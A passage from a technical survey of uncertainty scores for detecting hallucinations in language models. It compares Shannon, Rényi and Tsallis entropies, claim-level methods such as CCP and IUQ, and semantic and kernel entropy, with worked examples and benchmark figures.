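*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) measured the hidden probability for 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. With the top ten tokens visible, the median was below 0.0001. Even a hidden probability of 0.0001 could add between 0.02 and 6.3 to the Tsallis entropy of order 1/2, depending on how it is spread across the hidden tokens.

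Truncation therefore affects scores of order above 1 much less than scores of order below 1, for the same reason that Feng and colleagues consider order 2 less sensitive to unlikely tokens. A score of order 1/2 computed from only the visible tokens can still be useful, as it was in the mathematics experiments with ten tokens per position, but it differs from the full-vocabulary score and needs its own threshold.

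Shannon entropy usually loses little accuracy when computed from only the most probable tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between the entropy from the top 20 tokens and the exact value. *HALT* (2026) found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. But a high correlation over many positions doesn't rule out large errors at the rare positions where the distribution has a long tail, and the model may be most uncertain there.

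How a method treats the hidden probability matters most for these tokens. If a model splits its probability equally among 1,000 surnames and the service shows 20 of them, 98% of the probability is hidden. Moslonka and colleagues leave the hidden probability out, *HALT* rescales the visible probabilities to add up to 1, and *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) counts all the hidden tokens as one extra outcome.

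| Treatment of the hidden 98% | Shannon | Tsallis, q = 2 | Rényi, q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (full distribution) | 6.91 | 0.999 | 6.91 |
| Leave it out | 0.14 | 0.99998 | −0.92 |
| Rescale the visible tokens | 3.00 | 0.95 | 3.00 |
| Count it as one outcome | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.97 |

Leaving out the hidden surnames makes the Shannon entropy so low that a complete guess looks almost certain, and it makes the Rényi entropy of order 1/2 negative. Rescaling the 20 visible probabilities to sum to 1 gives ln 20 = 3.00, the highest possible value for 20 tokens, so the score still indicates high uncertainty but is the same for 1,000 equally likely candidates as for 20. Counting the hidden surnames as one outcome is a poor choice even at order 2, because the formula then treats 980 different names as one very likely name.

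Order 2 can also be inaccurate. Tsallis entropy stays close to its true value in two of the three cases, but converting it to Rényi entropy magnifies small errors when the Tsallis value is near its upper limit. Leaving out the hidden surnames would give a Rényi entropy of 10.8 instead of 6.91. An operator can avoid these problems by flagging any token with a large hidden probability, which is easy to calculate from the visible probabilities.

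Moslonka and colleagues note that the OpenAI service and the vLLM software typically return probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature they use for sampling. Scores for answers sampled at different temperatures are therefore usually all based on temperature-1 probabilities.

### Whether to divide by length

A sum of token scores usually grows with the length of an answer, while a mean does not. Which is better depends on whether longer answers are more likely to be wrong. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that dividing the sum by length made errors harder to detect on the competition problems of MATH500, where answer length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.85.

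On GSM8K's school math problems, length had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.63. Mean Shannon entropy did better than the sum for two models, by 0.041 and 0.011, and worse for the other two, by 0.032 and 0.042. These differences are still larger than most of those between orders 1/2 and 1 on this benchmark.

Length also matters when a score measures distance from the uniform distribution. For a vocabulary of n tokens, the Rényi divergence of a distribution from the uniform one is ln n minus its Rényi entropy. Averaging this divergence over an answer's tokens therefore ranks answers in the reverse order of their average Rényi entropy. Summing it includes a ln n term for every token, so longer answers would tend to look more confident.

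### Patterns in the token entropies

The mean also discards information about how uncertainty is spread over an answer. Two answers with the same mean can differ in their highest token entropy, or in whether entropy rises or falls from start to end.

Moslonka and colleagues used labelled answers to learn which features of the token distributions matter. They started from the mean Shannon entropy, calculated from the top 15 tokens. Their learned score gives separate weights to the contributions (−p log p) of the most likely token, the second most likely and so on. It uses both the average and the maximum of each contribution over the answer, because high uncertainty at one token can indicate a false statement even when the rest of the answer has low uncertainty. They fitted the weights on TriviaQA and applied them unchanged to another set of factual questions, WebQuestions. The table gives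 the AUROC.

| Model | TriviaQA, mean entropy | TriviaQA, learned | WebQuestions, mean entropy | WebQuestions, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.625 | 0.648 |
| Falcon-3-10B | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.682 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4 | 0.782 | 0.854 | 0.652 | 0.666 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.654 | 0.726 |

The average gain was 0.069 on TriviaQA and 0.040 on WebQuestions, so the weights still helped on new questions, but less. Like the order q, the weights determine how much unlikely tokens count, but there are 30 of them instead of one, with each of the 15 ranks having one weight for its average contribution and another for its maximum. The comparison introduces the weights and the maxima at the same time, so it does not show how much each contributed. The score levelled off with about eight to ten visible tokens. Moslonka and colleagues warn that the score can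 also flag hesitation about style, especially at the start of an answer, and they tested it mainly on short answers.

Without learned weights, the gain from such patterns can be tiny. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compared the token entropies of true and false answers for ten models on eight question sets. After they shifted the entropies so that both groups had the same mean, the distributions still differed significantly in all 80 combinations.

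Those tests involved large numbers of tokens, so even small differences were statistically significant. In the median combination before the shift, the share of tokens below any given entropy differed by at most 10 percentage points between true and false answers.

Villani and colleagues score an answer by combining the mean and maximum of its token entropies. They compute the share of tokens in a reference set with entropy below each of these two values, then take the geometric mean of the two shares. The score's median AUROC was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for mean entropy alone. It was the best of 44 variants, but they compared the variants on the same answers they used for the main results, with no held-out set.

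Switching between Rényi and Tsallis entropies of the same order could change the part of this score based on the mean, but not the part based on the maximum, because the share of tokens below a value depends only on how the tokens rank.

Other results conflict on which pattern matters. *REWIND* (2026) found that mean token entropy predicted wrong answers to reasoning problems with an AUROC of 0.746, better than the highest token entropy in the answer or the largest jump in entropy between neighbouring tokens. *ERR+* (2026) reports that on mathematics problems, the running average of token entropy falls steadily in correct reasoning after an initial exploratory phase but stays high in incorrect reasoning. However, these curves are averages over groups of attempts, and the averages can look distinct even when many individual attempts overlap.

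For agents, the relationship between entropy and errors can change direction. *AlphaDiana* (2026) examined mean token entropy for Gemma-4-31B-IT on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, using different harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools). When the model answered directly or used the OpenCode harness, wrong attempts tended to be long and have low entropy. With the ZeroClaw harness, wrong attempts had higher entropy than correct ones. A rule that flags high entropy would therefore miss many errors in the first two settings, and it would miss the same errors after any increasing rescaling of the final score and the threshold.

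*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores, including mean token entropy and the Rényi divergence from a uniform distribution. The study tested three open models on four tasks, ranging from short factual questions to summaries of supplied documents. The link between uncertainty and unsupported statements was often weak, and the ranking of the scores varied substantially between tasks and models. Some of the competitive scores ranked answers in much the same way, although they required very different amounts of computation.

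## Combining uncertainty across the claims in an answer

A model-written biography may contain 25 claims, most of them true. One score for the whole text does not show a reader which claims to check, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that a single token is too small a unit to carry meaning. Many recent methods therefore score each claim separately. An operator deciding about the whole answer must then combine these scores, and the right way to do so can depend on whether the claims tend to be wrong together.

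### Splitting an answer and scoring each claim

A language model usually splits the answer into claims. For example, it turns "She was born in 1976 in Osaka" into "She was born in 1976" and "She was born in Osaka". A score that uses token probabilities also needs a record of which tokens express each claim. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) split answers with GPT-4 and matched the words of each claim to the original text. The matching failed for about 5% of the claims from one of their models.

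*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) splits answers into claims with fixed rules instead of a language model. A new claim starts at punctuation marks and at common words such as "in" or "the". This takes 0.2% of the time needed to generate the answer and always preserves which tokens belong to each claim, but many of the pieces make sense only in context. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 17 datasets, labels whole answers instead, because smaller units are hard to define consistently across tasks as different as summaries and computer code.

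There are two main ways to score a claim. One is to pool the scores of its tokens, as in the previous section for whole answers. The other is to generate several more answers to the same prompt and measure the fraction that support the claim. If eight of ten other biographies also give Osaka as the birthplace, the claim has a support of 0.8.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues point out that a model can hesitate over a word for three reasons. It may be unsure which kind of fact to mention next, how to phrase the fact, or what the fact is. Only the last kind of uncertainty suggests an error. Their method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to remove the other two:

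1. Take the ten most likely words at a position, including the one the model wrote.
2. Put each alternative in place of the original word, and use a small language-inference model to judge whether the new text entails the original, contradicts it or is neutral.
3. Discard the neutral alternatives, which would have started a different kind of claim.
4. Divide the total probability of the entailing words by the total probability of the entailing and contradicting words.

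Suppose a model writes "After the war she became a lawyer", and its distribution for the last word is as follows.

| Word | Probability | Relation to "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| lawyer | 0.30 | original |
| attorney | 0.20 | entails |
| doctor | 0.10 | contradicts |
| member | 0.25 | neutral |
| resident | 0.15 | neutral |

The CCP of "lawyer" is (0.30 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.83, although the word had a probability of only 0.30. The uncertainty of the claim is one minus the product of the CCPs of its words, where function words such as "the" have a CCP of 1.

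Changing the entropy formula would not have the same effect as using CCP. If "attorney" and "doctor" swapped probabilities, the CCP would fall to 0.67, but the Shannon entropy of the five words would stay the same, as would their Rényi and Tsallis entropies at every order, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which word has which.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people. For the four models that wrote in English, CCP's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.08 higher than that of the maximum token entropy in the claim. With Mistral 7B, it was 0.66 against 0.60. On 100 claims that people had checked, CCP scored 0.78 and maximum token entropy 0.69. An automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia scored 0.72, but 100 claims are too few to tell whether CCP is better than the fact-checker.

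### Stronger methods from 2025 and 2026

CCP still leads the token-based scores on *MUCH*, which contains 20,751 claims from four small open models in four languages. Its AUROC is 0.772, against 0.737 for token entropy. CCP flags 48% of the false claims at a threshold that also flags 10% of the true ones. Unfiltered answers may be harder, because Dentan and colleagues kept only answers on which two GPT models agreed about every claim.

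Scores from repeated sampling do considerably better than token scores on long answers. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, compared both kinds on biographies and on articles about popular topics. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five models for the token scores and six for the others, because GPT-4o did not provide the token data.

| Claim score | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
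| Highest token entropy | 0.638 | 0.543 |
| CCP | 0.651 | 0.533 |
| Support among five sampled answers | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

IUQ supplements the support score by turning each claim into short questions, which the model answers separately, and lowering the confidence of claims that those answers contradict. This is meant to catch errors that the model repeats across samples. Fan and colleagues describe a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and invented a matching life story. Its other sampled biographies repeated the mistake, so the false claims had high support. When asked about the profession alone, in a new session, the model gave inconsistent answers.

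Questioning works less well without the support score. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, measured only whether a model's answers to such questions agreed with one another, and got AUROCs of 0.555 to 0.654. They attribute this to questions with several correct answers, such as "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", which can produce "comedian", "writer" and "actor".

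The best simple method tested used an inference model to estimate the probability that each of ten sampled answers entails the claim, then averaged those probabilities. Its AUROC was the highest or within 0.01 of the highest for every combination of five models and two question sets, where the highest AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. Removing the half of the claims with the lowest scores raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies from 72% to about 90%. Calibration was weaker, with an expected calibration error rarely below 0.1.

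Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations may do better still. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained them to detect invented names, dates and citations, whose tokens are easier to locate than those of a claim. For Llama-3.3-70B, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. It needed thousands of training examples labelled by another language model with web search. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels.

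### HalluEntity and false alarms

*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) examines how precisely token scores locate errors. Its dataset divides 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5 into 18,785 short units, such as a date or a place name, of which 15% are false. The study computed five scores with each of 17 open models. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B, at the threshold that best balances precision (the share of flagged units that are false) and recall (the share of false units that are flagged). The last column is calculated from the other figures.

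| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Share of units flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token surprise | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | about 62% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | about 76% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | about 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | about 29% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | about 26% |

Token entropy caught 86% of the false units but flagged about three-quarters of all units to do so, and CCP flagged nearly every unit. SAR and Focus, which take more account of context, did better. SAR weights each token's surprise by how much the sentence's meaning changes without that token. Focus considers only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and adds uncertainty from earlier words to later ones that depend on them. The last step helps because errors were four times as frequent in the last six words of a sentence as in the first six (36% against 9%), while the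 models' confidence rose over the sentence.

The choice of score mattered more than the choice of model, and larger models usually improved the results by less than 0.01. But two features of *HalluEntity* limit what it shows. First, words such as "he" and "on" count as true units, so Focus scores better by ignoring them, and it still raised many false alarms on names. Second, the scoring models had not written the text. Fadeeva and colleagues had earlier objected to this kind of test because one model's probabilities may be a poor measure of another model's uncertainty. This mismatch may partly explain why CCP did so much worse here than on *MUCH*.

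### The entropy of one true-or-false claim

Once a claim has a probability p of being true, the choice between Shannon, Rényi and Tsallis entropy no longer affects its rank. Write p as 1/2 + d, so that the probability of "false" is 1/2 − d. Then

Σ p^q = (1/2 + d)^q + (1/2 − d)^q.

Shannon, Rényi and Tsallis entropy all rank claims by how close each claim's probability p is to one half, at any positive order. Rényi and Tsallis entropy of order α depend on p through the sum p^α + (1 − p)^α. If p = 1/2 + d, replacing d with −d swaps the two terms, so the sum depends only on the distance of p from one half. As that distance grows, the sum rises for orders above 1 and falls for orders between 0 and 1, and both entropies fall in either case. Shannon entropy has the same symmetry and also falls, since its slope for positive d is −ln((1/2 + d) / (1/2 − d)), which is negative.

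| Probability that the claim is true | Shannon | Rényi, q = 2 | Tsallis, q = 2 | Tsallis, q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.828 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.545 | 0.42 | 0.769 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.397 |
| 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.397 |

The last two rows are identical because a claim that is almost certainly false is as predictable as one that is almost certainly true. A system that flags high entropy would flag neither. A claim can have such a low probability when it appears in the displayed answer but in hardly any of the other samples.

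Suppose two true claims have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.8, and two false ones have 0.4 and 0.05. Ranking them by 1 − p, the chance of being false, gives an AUROC of 1. Ranking them by any of the entropies gives 0.625, because the false claim at 0.05 ties with the true one at 0.95 and scores below the true one at 0.8.

When the entropies of several claims are added up, the choice of entropy can again change which answer ranks as more uncertain. For example, one answer might make a single claim with a 0.5 probability of being true, and another might make four claims with a probability of 0.95 each. The second answer is more uncertain by summed Shannon entropy (0.794 against 0.693 nats), but the first is more uncertain by summed Tsallis entropy of order 2 (0.5 against 0.38). The expected number of false claims avoids the need to choose an entropy. It can be calculated directly from the claim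 probabilities, and is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.2 for the second.

### Ten claims at 90%

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with a 0.9 probability of being true. The expected number of false claims is 10 × 0.1 = 1, whether or not the claims are independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

When each of ten claims has a 0.9 probability of being true, the chance that all ten are true depends on how the claims are related. If they are independent, it is 0.9^10 = 0.349. If they are either all true or all false, it is 0.9. If exactly one claim is always false, and each is equally likely to be that one, it is 0. Mixing the last two cases in different proportions gives every value from 0 to 0.9.

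| How the errors are related | Expected false claims | Chance that all are true | Shannon entropy of the whole | Tsallis entropy of the whole, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true or all false together | 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.18 |
| Independent | 1 | 0.349 | 3.251 | 0.863 |
| Exactly one always false | 1 | 0 | 2.303 | 0.9 |

However the claims depend on each other, the chance that all of them are true is at most the probability of the least likely claim and at least one minus the expected number of false claims. For ten claims that each have probability 0.99, these limits are 0.99 and 0.9, so dependence matters much less when errors are rare.

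Multiplying the claim probabilities assumes the claims are independent. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which scores AI agents' work this way, presents the product as a practical approximation. When claims overlap, multiplying counts the same doubt several times, so the product can be too low.

### Why the Tsallis rule does not supply the dependence

As with tokens, the extra term in the Tsallis rule for independent parts cannot account for dependence between claims. At a fixed order, the term depends only on the claims' separate probabilities, so it can be the same for dependent and independent pairs. Suppose "She was born in Paris", "She was born in France" and "She won a prize in 1962" each have a probability of 0.9, and the prize is unrelated to her birthplace. The first claim implies the second and they are equally probable, so they are true or false together. The first and third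 claims are independent, but the extra term is the same for both pairs.

At q = 2, the rule gives an entropy of 0.18 + 0.18 − 0.18² = 0.328 for both pairs of claims. This is correct for Paris and the prize, which are unrelated, but the true entropy for Paris and France is 0.18, because the second claim adds no uncertainty to the first.

Changing the entropy's order q does not remove the error. For two claims that always agree, the rule exceeds the true value by S(A) × Σ p^q, which is positive at every order. In the ten-claim example, the rule gives 0.863 in all three rows of the table.

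### Where information about dependence can come from

One source is joint sampling, in which the operator counts the sampled answers that support all ten claims at once, rather than those that support each claim separately. This takes many samples, because an estimate of 0.349 from only ten has a standard error of 0.15. It also measures how often the model repeats itself, so it would not detect a false premise shared by all the samples.

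Multiplying the probability of each claim given the earlier ones yields the exact joint probability, as it does for the tokens of an answer. For the Paris and France claims, this gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whereas multiplying their separate probabilities gives 0.81. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* notes that the order of the claims doesn't affect the result if the conditional probabilities are exact.

A third option is to model the dependence statistically. The beta-binomial model gives each answer its own error rate, so some answers contain many false claims and others few. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses it for a language model's repeated yes-or-no judgments, whose errors also cluster. For ten claims that each have a 0.9 probability of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.349 if the claims are independent, 0.48 if the correlation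 between them is 0.1, and 0.64 if it is 0.3.

### How strongly do errors cluster?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that the correlation between errors in biographies by GPT-4o was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. They also planted an error in the first sentence, such as a wrong date of birth, and let the model continue. The accuracy of the next sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the accuracy of everything after the first sentence did not fall. However, a date of birth has little bearing on the other facts in a biography, and a wrong profession might lead to more errors.

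Their correlation also leaves out an important kind of clustering, in which some answers have much higher error rates than others, for example because the person they describe is obscure. The calculation removes these differences by subtracting each answer's own average error rate.

In *MUCH*, false claims seem to cluster strongly within answers. At least one claim is false in 60.4% of the answers, and in those answers an average of 49.8% of the claims are false, so about 30% of claims are false overall. Answers have roughly four claims on average, and with four claims, independent errors would put at least one false claim in 76% of answers. A beta-binomial model needs a correlation of about 0.3 to lower this to 60%. The estimate is rough because answers vary in length. Some of the clustering also comes from differences between models and questions, which good claim scores may already reflect.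 Only the correlation that the scores don't capture makes the product of the claim probabilities wrong.

Steps in reasoning are more strongly linked. *LoRU* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.456 between a step's uncertainty and that of the step before it, but only 0.048 if the earlier step is scored outside its context. These correlations are between uncertainty scores, and correlations between errors may differ. According to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), treating claims separately is enough for biographies but not for reasoning, where a statement must follow from earlier ones. For such cases, *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a graph that shows which claims support others.

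Accounting for dependence between claims does not always improve a score by much. Fan and colleagues passed uncertainty from each claim to the ones after it, which raised the average AUROC on biographies from 0.849 to 0.856. However, they were testing how well the scores ranked individual claims, and dependence has a much larger effect on the probability that a whole answer is correct.

### Which combined score suits which use

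| Purpose | Quantity | Value for ten claims at 0.9 | Requires the dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark claims for a person to check | each claim's chance of being false | 0.1 each | no |
| Estimate how many corrections an answer needs | sum of these chances | 1 | no |
| Compare the average accuracy of answers | mean claim probability | 0.9 | no |
| Catch answers with one very doubtful claim | lowest claim probability | 0.9 | no |
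| Publish an answer only if every claim is true | chance that all are true | 0 to 0.9 (0.349 if independent) | yes |

None of these quantities is an entropy. The joint entropy of the claims is useful for a different purpose, deciding which claim to check first. If ten claims are either all true or all false, checking one shows whether the other nine are true. But calculating the joint entropy also requires knowing how the claims depend on each other.

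Bouchard and colleagues found that the mean claim score predicted an answer's share of true claims better than the minimum did, with correlations 0.10 to 0.17 higher on average. They still suggest the minimum for high-risk uses, where a single unsupported claim matters more than the average.

All five quantities also require well-calibrated claim probabilities. If ten claims are each assigned a probability of 0.9 but the true probability is 0.8, the expected number of false claims is 2 instead of 1, and the chance that all ten are true, assuming independence, is 0.107 instead of 0.349. Bouchard and colleagues report typical calibration errors of at least this size.

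An operator who needs whole answers to be correct can calibrate on whole answers, which avoids modelling how errors in different claims are related. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) records the score of the highest-scoring false claim in each labelled answer. With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th of these scores in ascending order. The system then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the threshold. If the new questions resemble the labelled ones, the remaining text is free of false claims at least 90% of the time, however the errors are related. The remaining text may be very short, and an answer with no claims left counts as a success.

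## Measuring disagreement among sampled answers

When a service hides token probabilities, an operator can still ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. For short factual answers, the usual measure of this agreement is semantic entropy, which applies Shannon's formula to groups of answers with the same meaning. Two studies from 2026 use Rényi entropy instead.

### Semantic entropy step by step

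Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in a 2024 article in *Nature*, which also covers models whose answer probabilities are hidden. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
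2. Sort the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if a language-inference model judges that each entails the other.
3. Calculate the Shannon entropy of the groups' probabilities.

Suppose that six of ten answers name Ottawa as the capital of Canada, three name Toronto and one names Montreal. If we use each group's share of the answers as its probability, the semantic entropy is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.898.

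This version is called discrete semantic entropy. The original version, which can be used when the model's answer probabilities are available, adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and divides each sum by the total for all groups.

The result of the second step can depend on the order of the answers, because the software compares each new answer with only one representative of each existing group. Suppose the inference model classifies A and B as equivalent, and B and C as equivalent, but not A and C. If B comes first, all three answers join one group and the entropy is 0. If A comes first, C starts a second group and the entropy is 0.637.

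Semantic entropy can also be high when the model is right. McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a piece of classical music composed by Ludwig van Beethoven." A model that names a different piece each time gets the highest possible semantic entropy, even if every answer is correct.

### Kernel language entropy

Semantic entropy treats any two groups as equally different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out that it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". Their method replaces the groups with degrees of similarity:

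1. An inference model compares every pair of answers in both directions. Each direction scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral relation and 0 for a contradiction.
2. A formula called the heat kernel turns these scores into a matrix of similarities. It treats the answers as a network and models how heat would spread along the links.
3. The matrix is scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. Its eigenvalues, a list of numbers that summarize the matrix, are then never negative and also add up to 1, like probabilities.
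4. Shannon's formula is applied to the eigenvalues. Physicists call the result von Neumann entropy.

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the answers have nothing in common, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.693, as for a fair coin. If s is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.325. If the answers are equivalent, the entropy is 0. When answers fall into groups with similarity 1 within each group and 0 between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are each group's share of the answers, so the method gives the discrete semantic entropy.

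Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models on five question sets, sampling ten answers per question. The table gives the AUROC for the two largest models.

| Question set | Llama 2 70B, discrete semantic entropy | Llama 2 70B, heat kernel | Falcon 40B, discrete semantic entropy | Falcon 40B, heat kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
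| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The average gain is 0.065. Both methods use Shannon's formula, so the improvement comes entirely from how they compare the answers.

### Rényi entropy of a similarity matrix

Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, change both how answers are compared and which entropy is used. They measure the similarity of two answers by combining an inference model's entailment scores with the distance between the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Each answer then belongs partly to several groups instead of wholly to one. They build a matrix from these soft groups and calculate the Rényi entropy of its eigenvalues, normally at order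 2.

They tested four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on four question sets, again with ten answers per question. Their method's AUROC averaged 0.819 over the 16 combinations, compared with 0.808 for kernel language entropy and 0.800 for semantic entropy.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, they changed one part at a time on the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives the average AUROC over the four question sets.

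| Version | AUROC | Difference from the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Full method (order 2, soft groups, ten answers) | 0.8086 | |
| Order 0.2 | 0.7812 | −0.0274 |
| Order 0.5 | 0.7899 | −0.0187 |
| Order 1 (Shannon) | 0.7961 | −0.0125 |
| Order 5 | 0.8027 | −0.0059 |
| Order 10 | 0.7997 | −0.0089 |
| Hard groups | 0.7940 | −0.0146 |
| Similarity almost entirely from embeddings | 0.7943 | −0.0143 |
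| Similarity almost entirely from entailment | 0.8037 | −0.0049 |
| Five answers | 0.7745 | −0.0341 |
| Three answers | 0.7291 | −0.0795 |

Replacing Shannon entropy with entropy of order 2 helped about as much as replacing hard groups with soft ones. The gain from changing the order ranged from 0.003 on BioASQ, which is within the variation between runs, to 0.023 on Natural Questions. Increasing the number of answers from five to ten helped almost three times as much as changing the order.

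Ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.8006 on the same model. The new method beat that score at order 2 but not at order 1, and the version with hard groups fell below it even at order 2. Li and Du did not try order 2 with the ordinary groups. They also chose the order using the same question sets as in their main results, so the gain may be partly due to overfitting.

A higher order could plausibly help with a similarity matrix. If ten answers all mean the same thing, but small differences in wording give each pair a similarity of 0.9 instead of 1, the eigenvalues of a simple similarity matrix are 0.91 and nine values of 0.01. If nine answers are identical and one contradicts them, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1.

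| Ten answers | Shannon | Rényi, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten paraphrases with similarity 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.188 |
| Nine identical answers and one contradiction | 0.325 | 0.198 |

Shannon entropy is higher for the harmless paraphrases because it gives considerable weight to the nine small eigenvalues. Order 2 narrowly reverses the ranking. Li and Du also attribute the poor results at low orders to small eigenvalues that often reflect noise. The speech recognition study got its best results at orders below 1, but it used distributions taken directly from the model rather than from ten samples.

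At order 2, the eigenvalues aren't needed, because the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. For a simple similarity matrix, the Tsallis entropy is therefore one minus the average squared similarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. This may help explain why a much simpler score, which measures how similar each answer is to the others and involves no entropy, did nearly as well in Li and Du's tests, with an average AUROC of 0.814.

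### Semantic Rényi entropy with a quantum-inspired adjustment

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, keep the hard groups but use Rényi entropy of order 2. They also adjust the answers' probabilities, because these may be unreliable. Their method represents the probabilities as a state of a quantum system simulated on ordinary hardware, disturbs the system slightly and measures how much each part changes. It then adjusts the probabilities to raise the entropy while keeping them close to the originals, allowing larger changes to the unstable ones.

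The 116 experiments covered eight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, four question sets, short and sentence-length answers, and three levels of numerical precision. The adjusted score beat ordinary semantic entropy in most head-to-head comparisons. The experiments are not independent tests, since many use the same model and questions at a different precision.

This comparison changes the entropy and adjusts the probabilities at the same time. In an appendix, Vipulanandan and colleagues compare the entropies without the adjustment and report that Shannon entropy had a slightly better AUROC than Rényi entropy. They chose Rényi entropy because it fits the mathematics of their quantum model. They link Shannon's advantage to its wider range of values, but a wider range cannot by itself raise AUROC, which depends only on how the answers are ranked.

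Their worked example also mixes the two changes. They asked a model ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. Five answers were "Saudi Arabia" and the other five each named a different country. They report a Shannon entropy of 0.225 and an adjusted Rényi entropy of 0.130, and attribute the drop to the adjustment. Calculating the two missing values from their group probabilities suggests a different explanation. All values use base-10 logarithms.

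| Group probabilities | Shannon | Rényi, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 0.225 | 0.101 |
| After the adjustment | 0.271 | 0.130 |

The adjustment raises both entropies. The reported fall in entropy comes from switching to Rényi entropy, which at order 2 never exceeds Shannon entropy. Vipulanandan and colleagues also write that the adjustment raises the probability of Saudi Arabia, but in their table it falls from 0.888 to 0.859.

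Their weighting of the groups has a larger effect than either change. The model gave "Saudi Arabia" a probability of 0.578, and the calculation adds this probability each of the five times the answer appeared. Likely answers therefore get extra weight, because they appear more often and add a larger probability each time. On average, this squares the probabilities, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature to 1/2.

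| How the groups are weighted | Share of Saudi Arabia | Shannon | Rényi, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the probability each time the answer appears | 0.888 | 0.225 | 0.101 |
| Add the probability of each distinct answer once | 0.614 | 0.541 | 0.384 |
| Count the answers | 0.500 | 0.651 | 0.523 |

Such large gaps may be unusual. For sentence-length answers, McCabe and colleagues found that weighting answers by probability gave, on average, almost the same group probabilities as counting them.

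### How often the order can change the ranking

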